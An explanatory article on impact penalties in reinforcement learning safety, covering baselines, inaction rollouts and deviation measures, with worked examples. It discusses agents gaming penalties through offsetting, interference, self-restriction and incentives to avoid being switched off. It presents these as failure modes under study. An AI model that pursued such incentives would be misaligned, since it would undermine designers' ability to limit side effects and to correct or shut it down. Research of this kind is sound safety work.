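# Impact penalties and the choice of action set in reinforcement learning safety

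## What an impact penalty is and where the action set enters

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to the agent's measured effect on the world. Designers use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, to compensate for rewards that leave something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey of ways learning systems could cause accidents, gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task did not require.

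A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can attach a negative reward to breaking it. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every such disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, says that writing out all these constraints is labour-intensive and brittle. The list of constraints also grows with the agent's abilities. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give the example of the goal "cure this person's cancer", which a powerful system could satisfy by killing the patient and every cell in her body. A ban on killing would need further bans on imprisonment, loss of liberty and so on.

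A blanket rule against irreversible change forbids too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. This requires breaking eggs, so a rule that the starting state must always stay reachable would stop the agent however high the reward for the omelette. They want a method that lets the agent break the eggs but keeps it from breaking the vase. A penalty can do this because a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

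One reason to penalize change as such comes from Amodei and colleagues, who expect side effects to be bad on average because the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat everything else. Designers can usually write the task part, and a penalty on change only roughly approximates the rest. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless. Increasing the penalty does not fix this, and a large enough penalty makes the plant stop operating.

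### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent acts in a series of time steps. At each step the world is in some state, which for the robot might consist of its own position, the box's position and the vase's condition. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number.

The action set is the list of actions the agent can choose from. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, uses one set of actions for the whole environment, whereas course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) give each state its own set, so "open the door" may be available only in front of a door. In either case, the set is part of the problem description, and someone has to supply it before any calculation begins.

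Work on side effects adds a null action, written ∅, to the action set to represent doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as the action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards over time, usually with discounting. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is typically a little below 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from that state onwards. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted total if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes these as V and Q, or V\* and Q\* when the policy is the best one available.

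Suppose the robot is two moves from its target, reaching the target gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Moving forward now gives no reward on this step and 1 on the next, so its Q-value is 0.9. Taking the null action first delays the reward by one step, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The optimal value of the state is the larger of the two, 0.9. If the designer deletes "forward" from the action set and leaves no other way to reach the target, the state's optimal value and the null action's Q-value both drop to zero, although the room is unchanged.

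### The penalty and its weight

Most proposals share one general form. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it receives

r(s, a) − λ · d(s′, b)

Here r is the task reward and b is the baseline, the state with which the agent's effect is compared, such as the starting state or the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between s′ and b as a number, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight. (Armstrong and Levinstein write μ for the weight, and Krakovna and colleagues write β.) The baseline is a point of comparison, not a standard for how well the agent should perform. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this distinction between the impact-penalty literature and its own use of a reference value. The same form appears in current work under other names. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*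 (2026), which considers medical decisions such as surgery for early-stage patients, subtracts a weighted harm rate from an action's outcome and measures the harm against a reference action.

In an invented example, the robot earns 10 for taking the short route through the vase and 9 for the detour, which takes longer. Moving the box is itself a change, so it counts as a deviation of 1, and breaking the vase adds 4. Doing nothing earns 0 and has a deviation of 0. The table gives the total for each course of action at three weights to show the weight's effect.

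| Course | Task reward | Deviation | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | −40 |
| Around the vase | 9 | 1 | 8.9 | 8 | −1 |
| Null action throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1 the robot still breaks the vase, with 1 it goes around it, and with 10 it leaves the box where it is. The detour scores highest for any weight between 0.25 and 9. If the same robot must also make an omelette, which earns a reward of 10 and unavoidably adds a deviation of 5, the weight has to stay below 2 for making it to be worthwhile. The deviation measure doesn't distinguish changes the task requires from other changes, so the weight has to be balanced against the rewards so that the robot breaks the eggs but not the vase.

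The range of λ looks wide only because the deviation measure in the example ignores harmless changes. If the measure also registered 40 units of harmless change whenever the robot moved, perhaps because it tracked air currents, the route through the vase would total 10 − 45λ and the detour 9 − 41λ. The detour would beat the vase route only when λ exceeded 0.25, but by then both totals would be negative and the robot would do nothing. Below about 0.22 it would break the vase, so no weight would make it take the detour. Lindner and colleagues describe this problem in environments that are highly sensitive to ordinary actions, where the penalty either stops the agent altogether or is too weak to restrain it.

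Armstrong and Levinstein distrust the obvious way to find a good weight, which is to start with one so large that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Designers might lower the weight a million times without effect and then, on the next step, skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, add that the designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, since a capable agent may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

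Results in small environments have been more encouraging. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested a penalty on changes in what the agent could still achieve on goals other than its task, and reported that one can seemingly lower the penalty's weight, λ, until the agent behaves effectively. The paper also made λ easier to interpret by dividing the penalty by the total that the agent could still have achieved on those other goals after doing nothing. In most of the test environments, the episode ends when the agent reaches its target, after which it can achieve nothing more on any goal. The scaled penalty for arriving is therefore exactly 1, and a target with a reward of 1 yields 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67, and at any weight above 1 the agent never finishes the task. A bad setting does no harm in these environments, so the results do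 not answer the worry about jumping over the safe range.

The number λ can be interpreted in more than one way. Turner and colleagues read it, loosely, as the designer's degree of belief that the task reward is wrong. Lindner and colleagues note that it can also stand for a limit on impact, since maximising reward minus a weighted penalty can give the same solution as maximising reward under a suitable constraint. λ also has to convert units when the deviation measure is not on the same scale as the reward. Armstrong and Levinstein add the condition that the task's own utility should have an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach, while the penalty should have none, because otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of impact.

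### From features of the world to attainable values

In a manuscript dated 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein defined impact without an action set. They compared the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it never is. To give the second case a well-defined probability, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it.

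Their best-known way of measuring the difference is called "twenty billion questions". The designers choose a huge and varied list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same if they agree on all of these variables. The AI estimates the probability of each combination of values if it is on and if it is off, and the penalty is the largest gap between the two estimates. If one combination has probability 0.30 with the AI on and 0.28 with it off, another has 0.05 and 0.15, and no other gap is larger, the penalty is 0.10. The calculation needs only the AI's predictions, so nobody has to measure the variables. The designers must leave out any variable tied too directly to whether the AI is on, such as its electricity consumption.

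The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control of the world could set them all to the expected values, so the penalty has to take effect before then. Choosing the variables is also difficult. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift. Choosing which physical quantities to include therefore requires some guidance about which ones people care about.

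*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the idea into mainstream machine learning in 2016 under the name "impact regularizer", and compared the agent's policy with a passive one. Doing nothing now meant something the agent itself could do, rather than the agent never being switched on. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder other states have become to reach. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and his co-authors developed between 2018 and 2020, replaced states with auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the task's. It penalizes changes in the best score the agent could achieve on each of them. The argument for AUP is that designers can correct a faulty reward later only if the agent has not destroyed what the correct one would need, and an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay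 able to pursue that one. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method from toy grids to SafeLife, a suite of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

### Where the action set enters

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent could do next, whereas the twenty billion questions concern only how the world turns out. Amodei and colleagues had already discussed a penalty on empowerment, which shows the trouble that measuring an agent's options can cause. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions can share with the future state. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses has two options and therefore at most one bit of empowerment, while an agent with eight distinguishable ways of arranging paper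 clips has three bits. Turner and colleagues dismissed empowerment as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding".

The action set enters their own penalty, which does not count bits, in four places. First, the designer has to name one action as the null action, and Amodei and colleagues remark that for a robot carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping may be far from passive. Second, the attainable value of each auxiliary goal is the score of the best future behaviour, so it depends on every action the calculation allows the agent later. Third, the penalty applies to one action at a time, so its total depends on action granularity, that is, on whether crossing the room is a single action or forty small ones. Fourth, the whole calculation uses an assumed action set, the actions that the designer assumes the agent has or that the agent's model of the world includes, which may differ from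 the actions the agent really has.

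## What the agent's effect is compared with

The penalty formula compares the state the agent brings about with a baseline state b, and the designer must supply a rule that produces b at every step. Most papers use one of three rules. In what follows, s₀ is the agent's starting state, sₜ is the actual state at time t, and bₜ is the baseline at time t.

The starting-state baseline sets bₜ to s₀ at every step. The inaction baseline sets bₜ to the state the world would have reached by time t if the agent had taken the null action at every step since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline sets bₜ to the state that would have followed sₜ₋₁, the actual previous state, if the agent had taken the null action instead of its latest action. The stepwise baseline therefore includes the effects of all the agent's earlier actions.

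To use the starting state as a baseline, an agent only has to record it. The other two baselines depend on events that never happened, so the agent needs a model of the world to compute them. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model and left methods that don't need one to later work.

Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi environment shows a problem with penalizing an agent for differences from the starting state. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to walk to a goal square, and one of two equally short routes crosses the dish's square, which takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, the agent cannot restore the starting state. The penalty therefore applies to the agent even though the customer ate the sushi, and the agent can avoid it by removing the dish. The researchers call this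 behaviour interference. It can arise wherever other people or natural processes make irreversible changes.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer also eats the sushi in the imagined world where the agent does nothing. But it creates a different incentive in the Vase environment, where the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the imagined world, the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can end the resulting penalties by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt. This behavior, called offsetting, occurs only if the deviation measure penalizes the rescue. A measure that counts only irreversible losses does not penalize lifting a vase that the agent could put back, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

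The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each action once, in the step when the agent receives any reward for it. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline also has the vase safely beside the belt, so returning it to the belt no longer brings the agent closer to the baseline.

A penalty that compared each state with the previous one would need no model. But being switched off would greatly change what a running agent can achieve, so the penalty would give the agent a reason to avoid it.

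### One vase under each baseline

A small invented version of the vase problem lets us count the differences. The belt moves one square after every action, and the vase starts two moves from the end, so it breaks at time 2 if nobody touches it. The episode lasts five steps, the penalty weight is 1, and the agent earns 10 for lifting the vase off the belt at the first step. The deviation is 1 if the vase is whole in one of the two compared states and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. The agent can rescue the vase and leave it off the belt, rescue it and put it back on the same square at the second step so that it breaks at time 3, or take the null action at every step.

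The starting-state baseline always compares the current state with one in which the vase is whole. The agent gets no penalty if it rescues the vase and then leaves it alone. It gets a penalty of 1 at each of times 3, 4 and 5 if it puts the rescued vase back, and at each of times 2 to 5 if it never touches the vase. It therefore rescues the vase and leaves it alone.

In the inaction baseline, the vase is whole at time 1 and broken from time 2 on. The agent that leaves the rescued vase alone now receives a penalty of 1 at each of four steps. The agent that puts it back is penalized only at time 2, when the vase is back on the belt but has not yet fallen.

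With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero for all three courses of action. The vase is whole at the first step whether the agent lifts it or waits, and at the second whether the agent puts it back or waits. When the vase breaks at the third step, the agent has just taken the null action, so the actual state and the baseline are identical. The penalty no longer gives the agent a reason to put the vase back, but it gives no reason not to either.

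| Course | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise | Stepwise with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, then leave alone | 10 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Rescue, then put back | 7 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Null action throughout | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds a correction for delayed effects. After each action, the calculation simulates two more null actions in both the actual world and the baseline world, and compares the results. Lifting the vase now brings a penalty of 1, because the vase would otherwise soon have broken. Putting it back adds another 1, because the vase will then break and otherwise would not have, so the agent does best by leaving the rescued vase alone.

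The starting-state baseline also gives the right answer in this example, but only because the change it penalizes is bad. Suppose the belt carries sushi, the customer eats it at time 2, and the agent earns nothing for removing it. With the starting-state baseline, the same arithmetic gives −4 for leaving the dish and 0 for taking it away. Leaving the dish carries no penalty under the inaction baseline or the stepwise baseline with rollouts, while taking it carries a penalty of 4 under the former and 1 under the latter.

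### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Without inaction rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses any harm that takes longer than one step to appear. An agent could drop a vase from a tall building, and by the time the vase hit the ground, the crash would already be the default outcome. An inaction rollout is a simulated run of null actions. To catch delayed harm, the calculation compares a rollout from the actual state sₜ with one from the baseline bₜ.

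Researchers have compared the two runs in different ways. Turner's formulation, restated in his comment on *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, takes the best value the agent could achieve after its action followed by N − 1 null actions, and subtracts the best value it could achieve after N null actions. This is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after step N. The discussion *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* describes comparing the action followed by k null actions with k + 1 null actions, for every positive k.

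Krakovna and colleagues combine all the later moments into one number. For each thing of value x, such as the ability to reach a certain state, they define a rollout value

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · [Vₓ(s₍₀₎) + γVₓ(s₍₁₎) + γ²Vₓ(s₍₂₎) + …]

where s₍ₖ₎ is the state after k null actions from s. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty then depends on the difference between the rollout values of sₜ and bₜ. Let V be 1 while a vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. If the agent's action leads the vase to break n steps later, and it would otherwise have stayed whole, the difference works out at exactly γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a vase that breaks after two steps costs 0.81, and one that breaks after fifty costs about 0.005. With γ = 0.99 the second figure rises to about 0.61. So there is no cut-off at which harm becomes free, but an agent with heavy discounting can still make harm cheap by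 delaying it.

A rollout also assumes that the agent stops acting after the action under test, which gives strange results for actions that only make sense as part of a sequence. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it cannot prepare its landing, so the calculation penalizes it for a fall that would never have happened. They suggest that the rollout after the action follow another policy, such as the agent's actual one. The baseline run can still use null actions.

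### When the agent ought to undo its own work

Removing every incentive to offset also removes useful ones. Lindner and colleagues discuss an example from a later paper by Krakovna and her co-authors, in which an agent must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside and break it. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase once, when it opens the door. Closing the door behind it doesn't reduce that penalty, because by then the baseline already includes the open door and the coming breakage. The inaction baseline would handle this case correctly, because it compares the outcome with a house where the door stayed closed and the vase is intact.

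Krakovna has also described a more serious case, in which a car drives along a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, the null action keeps it moving at constant speed. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout from the first acceleration ends with the pedestrian's death, so the agent is penalized for the death as it sets off, whether or not it later stops. At the light, driving on is the default and adds no penalty. If the deviation measure penalizes changes in either direction, braking adds a penalty because it saves someone who dies in the baseline. If the measure penalizes only losses, braking adds no penalty, but the reward for arriving sooner still favours driving on. If the baseline were inaction since the start, the agent would be penalized for the death itself and would have a reason to brake.

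Lindner and colleagues separate good offsetting from bad by its relation to the task. Opening a door is a means to the task, so the agent should close it afterwards. Saving the vase is the purpose of clearing the belt, so the agent should leave the vase intact. Neither baseline makes this distinction, since the inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both.

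One proposed remedy is to return to the inaction baseline and change the task reward so that the agent receives some in every state where the task remains done. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues find three faults with this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Many tasks have no single completed state and give reward gradually. Finally, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

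Where rewards are rare, a designer could instead restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns one. In the numerical example, the baseline would restart at time 1 with the vase beside the belt. Leaving the vase there would total 10, and putting it back would total 7. The shopper would still close the door, since it earns nothing until it reaches the shop. Lindner and colleagues suggest a more general approach based on a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The penalty would discourage the agent from undoing anything caused by reaching the goal and leave it free to undo everything else. They propose this only for tasks with a definite goal state, and extending it to other tasks remains an open problem.

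### Preferences that change over time

In 2020 Armstrong raised an objection that applies to all three baselines. He calls an agent time-inconsistent between two moments if, at the earlier one, it would give up some reward to restrict its own choices at the later one. Such an agent can be exploited, since somebody can take reward from it in exchange for a restriction that brings it no real advantage.

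*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* gives the example of a robot on a grid that can move north, south, east or west, or take the null action. The robot is rewarded the first time it stands on a blue button, which is eight steps from where it starts. The penalty tracks one auxiliary goal, which is rewarded the first time the robot stands on a red button. On the direct route to the blue button, the robot is seven steps from the red button at the start, three steps from it halfway, and seven steps from it at the end.

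Suppose the rewards for the blue and red buttons are both 1, γ = 0.9 and the penalty weight is 1. When the robot is n steps from the red button, the red goal's value is 0.9ⁿ. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for each move is the difference between the red goal's value after moving and its value after standing still. When these penalties are added along the route, the intermediate terms cancel and leave 2(γ³ − γ⁷), or about 0.50. The blue button is eight steps away, so its reward is worth only γ⁸, or 0.43. This is less than the penalty, so the robot stays where it is.

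Suppose the robot can also block its own southward moves for the next twelve turns, using an action that takes no time. The red button lies to the south, so the quickest way to reach it is now to stand above it until the block ends and then go three squares down, which takes fifteen turns in all. Blocking therefore incurs a single penalty of γ⁷ − γ¹⁵, or about 0.27. Walking to the blue button then adds no penalty, because the time needed to reach the red one depends on when the block ends and is the same from every square on the route. The total is 0.43 − 0.27 = 0.16, which is better than staying put, so the robot blocks itself. It would give up as much as 0.16 of reward to be able to do so.

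The starting-state and inaction baselines lead to the same result in another way. In both, the imaginary robot never moves and is always seven steps from the red button. The actual robot, n steps away, is penalized at every step by the difference between γⁿ and γ⁷, which adds up to about 0.94 along the direct route. It could avoid the whole penalty if it could restrict its moves so that the red button was always seven turns away. Armstrong points out that this differs from ordinary cases of time inconsistency, in which an agent restricts itself to prevent something it would otherwise do later. The robot never had the goal of reaching the red button. It restricts moves that it would not have made, solely because being able to make them adds to the penalty.

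Turner accepted that this was a key problem. He added that the restriction can sometimes be welcome, since an agent might reduce its general abilities and gain power only in the narrow way its task requires. Another reply was that the problem came from how Armstrong had set up the example. A penalty such as AUP gives the agent an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximises one is normally consistent over time. The inconsistency appears because the free action changes the penalty but is not part of the model of the world. The designer can remove the formal inconsistency by recording in each state whether the block is on, but the reward then depends on that record, and the robot still blocks itself.

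In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong writes the penalty as a function of the environment, the action set, the current state and the baseline. If the penalty does not depend on the action set, it is a reward on states alone, and the agent gains nothing by shrinking its own future choices. AUP and relative reachability do depend on the action set, because both search over everything the agent could do next. Replacing the stepwise baseline would not remove the agent's incentive to shrink its choices, because that incentive comes from the search.

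He then qualified his result with a case in which "south" stays on the list of actions, but a new state is defined where it has the same effect as the null action. The action set is now fixed and the agent counts as consistent, yet it still steers itself into a state where it cannot go south. A commenter asked whether a free action can exist, since an agent that breaks its own legs must do so by some action, which ought to be part of the model. A complete model would settle what to call the behaviour but would not remove the incentive, as the reply about bringing the block inside the model shows.

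### Which action counts as doing nothing

Two of the three baselines, and every rollout, depend on the null action. The designer has to specify it, because nothing in the mathematics marks any action in the set as inaction. AUP uses this specified action in its calculation, rather than having the agent search its action set for whichever action currently disturbs the world least.

An agent that is off for one step is still present in the world, unlike Armstrong and Levinstein's agent, which never runs. Lindner and colleagues note that this difference matters because a machine's presence alone can affect what happens around it. For example, people may walk around a motionless robot or wait for it to finish.

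*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes in its notation between an agent that does nothing and one that is not deployed. Each of the agent's actions has its own table of transition probabilities, and a separate table, P_∅, describes how the world changes without the agent. The baseline value, V^∅, is the expected discounted total of the designer's true reward under P_∅, and performance below it counts as detrimental.

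The paper's worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares in which the state of the world is a single square and the designer likes some squares better than others. Without the agent, people keep improving things, and at each step the world moves one square closer to the designer's favourite with probability 0.8. When the agent is in charge, it can choose "left", "right", "up", "down" or "stay". The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflects how good the world already was and 3.7 reflects what people would go on to do. An agent that always chose "stay" would keep the world in its starting state and collect only the 4.1. If the designer had named "stay" as the null action, the inaction baseline would also have been 4.1, and this agent would have appeared to have no impact even though it stopped all further progress.

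The paper measures how bad such a loss is against a second reference point, the orthogonal value V^⊥, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the grid it is zero. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅

By this definition, the agent that stays forever is η-catastrophic for every η up to about 0.47, which means it has lost nearly half of the difference in value between the baseline and a world arranged without regard to human wishes.

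In some environments, the null action is itself dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues consider a car on a winding road, where taking the null action at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the outcome is compared with a crash, so a deviation measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for the spill. A measure that counts changes in both directions is no better, because it penalizes the agent for every turn of the wheel that keeps the car on the road. Lindner and colleagues add that returning to the inaction baseline does not always solve the problem. If the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, inaction from the start also leads to a crash.

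One substitute is a default policy that designers know to be safe, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues think this could work but find it hard to define such a policy independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues say that building one from expert knowledge takes time and is not always feasible. They regard this as an unsolved problem that researchers must solve before impact penalties can be used for tasks that need continuous control. Another idea is to train a deliberately simple policy and use its choices as the default. This would capture what normally happens on a road without anyone having to write it down, but the penalty would then treat any harm the simple policy causes as normal.

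Another substitute is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent can delegate the decision to a human at every step. The reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. For the car, this compares the agent with a human driver. Using this reference in an impact penalty would require the agent to predict what the human would have done, which is harder than predicting the result of a fixed null action.

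The same paper considers and rejects a random policy as the baseline, although it is a common zero point for scores in reinforcement learning. In many environments random actions achieve almost nothing and resemble inaction, but in others they could do great damage, just as steering a car at random would be no safer than not steering it.

The null action has a separate weakness as a baseline. In a chaotic world, taking one step instead of standing still may eventually change the weather everywhere, so any single imagined course of events soon looks quite different from the actual one. Comparing probabilities instead addresses this. Following a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein, Lindner and colleagues compare p(sₜ | A), the probability of a state given the agent's actions, with p(sₜ | B), its probability given the baseline's actions. Both probabilities average over disturbances that the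 agent did not cause. A storm may arrive on another day because the robot moved, but the chance of a storm on any given day hardly changes. At the time, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that had put this into practice. The method also leaves open what B should be, so it does not help when the null action is itself dangerous.

Averaging can also hide what the agent does in individual cases. Suppose a person walking through a room knocks over a vase one time in ten. An agent watching the person could save the vase each time this was about to happen and break it itself on one in nine of the other occasions. The vase still breaks with probability 0.1, so a penalty based only on changes in that probability is zero, although the agent has interfered in some cases and done damage in others. Detecting this requires comparing the agent's behaviour with what the person was about to do on that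 occasion, a single imagined course of events of the kind that averaging replaces.

### The scrambler

Armstrong constructed a case in which the label "null action" comes apart from doing nothing. Imagine a device, the scrambler, between the agent and the rest of the world. While it is off, the agent's actions pass through unchanged. One of the agent's actions switches it on, and from then on it replaces each action with another before the action reaches the outside world. Number the l actions from 0 to l − 1, with the null action as number 0. When the agent chooses action i, the scrambler delivers action j, where

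j ≡ i + f(h) (mod l)

Here h is the history so far and f is a fixed function. The output of f looks random, but anyone who knows f can compute it. "Mod l" means the count restarts at 0 after l − 1.

Suppose a robot has five actions: null (0), north (1), east (2), south (3) and west (4). Suppose also that f gives 3, then 1, then 4 for the next three steps. If the robot chooses the null action three times, it will go south, north and west. To stand still, it has to choose east, west and north, since 2 + 3, 4 + 1 and 1 + 4 all equal 5, which counts as 0. Switching on the scrambler therefore changes which command produces which movement, but the outside world stays the same and the robot can still do everything it could do before.

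AUP with inaction rollouts nevertheless gives the switch a high penalty. In the baseline rollout, the scrambler is off and the null actions leave the robot where it is, but in the rollout after the switch, the same actions make it wander. The robot therefore ends up in different places, where it can achieve the auxiliary goals to different degrees. Armstrong remarks that one could even choose f to maximize the penalty.

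Turner replied that a high penalty is correct. The calculation treats the null action specially, and an agent that switches on the scrambler can no longer take that action and have nothing happen. Losing that ability is a real change in what the agent can do. Turner said the penalty would be close to zero if the device rearranged only the other actions. This follows from the definition, since the rollouts would then be unchanged and the best achievable score on each goal would be the same under the new labels.

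Armstrong called this a valid point but did not think it settled the matter. The scrambler is deterministic and the agent knows how it works, so the agent can leave the world alone at every step by choosing the right label. The agent has lost only the link between one particular label and inaction, but the penalty counts this as a large effect on the world. He concluded that the measure tracks something subtly different from what its users suppose. He did not press the objection, because mistaking a small impact for a large one should not make the agent behave badly, except in cases of blackmail, where somebody offers to keep the scrambler off in return for a favour.

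His reassurance applies to an agent that can choose not to switch the scrambler on. If a wiring fault switched it on instead, every later penalty would still use the null action as its baseline. The agent would then receive no penalty for choosing null, even though null would send the robot off in arbitrary directions, and the penalty would fall on the actions that kept the robot still.

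## How the measured impact depends on the available actions

The scrambler raised the penalty by changing what the null action does. Adding or removing other actions can also change the penalty, even if the null action and the outside world stay the same. This is because the usual deviation measures compare what the agent could bring about from the actual state s′ with what it could bring about from the baseline b.

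### Three deviation measures

The simplest measure that Krakovna and colleagues consider is unreachability, which expresses how hard it is to get from the actual state back to the baseline. It uses a reachability function. For any two states x and y,

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and max_π means that the calculation uses the best policy for getting there. The reachability discount γᵣ is at most 1. If it is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Unreachability is then

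d_UR(s′; b) = 1 − R(s′; b)

When γᵣ = 1, R does not depend on the number of steps and equals the highest probability of ever reaching the state. The measure then penalizes only changes that the agent may be unable to undo.

Unreachability can't exceed 1, and any fully irreversible change brings it to 1, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. The same problem appears in the Box environment, where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will stay forever, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, from where the agent can push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement in either case. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes. With all three baselines tested, the agent took the shorter route and pushed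 the box into the corner.

Maximum unreachability can also remove a bad incentive by accident. In the Sushi environment with the starting-state baseline, the agent can never return to the starting state, so unreachability is 1 whatever it does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post summarizing this work, describes this as equivalent to a movement penalty, which gives the agent no reason to take the dish off the belt.

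Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d_RR(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(s′; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula takes the amount by which s has become harder to reach, counts it as 0 if s has become easier to reach, and averages the results. A box in the corner puts every arrangement with the box elsewhere out of reach, so this route now costs more than pushing the box to the right.

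Comparing reachability state by state also detects when an agent trades some reachable states for others. Suppose the agent destroys the sushi and puts a vase on the belt in its place. It can no longer reach the states that contain sushi, but it can now reach some that contain a vase. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not penalize the destruction. Relative reachability counts the lost states and gives no credit for the new ones.

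Attainable utility replaces the states with a set 𝓡 of auxiliary goals:

d_AU(s′; b) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(s′)|

Vᵣ(s) is the optimal value of state s for reward r. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), an essay by Turner on his site TurnTrout, compares the difference between utility and attainable utility to the difference between the money a person has and the money they could still make within a year by acting as well as possible. The AUP penalty in *Conservative Agency* makes the same comparison from the state before the action, using optimal Q-values:

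Penalty(s, a) = Σᵣ |Qᵣ(s, a) − Qᵣ(s, ∅)|

Krakovna and colleagues cover relative reachability and attainable utility with one general formula, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s′; b) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s′))

Here x ranges over the things whose attainability the measure tracks, wₓ is the weight of each, and f turns a difference in value into a penalty. For relative reachability, x is a state, wₓ is 1/|S| and f(d) = max(d, 0). For attainable utility, x is an auxiliary goal, wₓ is 1/|𝓡| and f(d) = |d|. A designer can reproduce the reachability values with attainable utility by using one goal per state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, provided the agent can't collect the same reward twice in an episode. Unreachability does not quite fit this form, because it tracks a single state, b, which can change at every step.

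Naiff and Goel also list the future tasks approach as a variant. For each state s, it credits the agent with γ raised to the larger of two numbers, the steps needed to reach s from s′ and the steps needed to reach s from b. In a deterministic environment, this credit equals the smaller of R(s′; s) and R(b; s), which is R(b; s) minus the loss that relative reachability counts. For a fixed baseline, maximizing the total credit is therefore equivalent to minimizing the relative reachability penalty.

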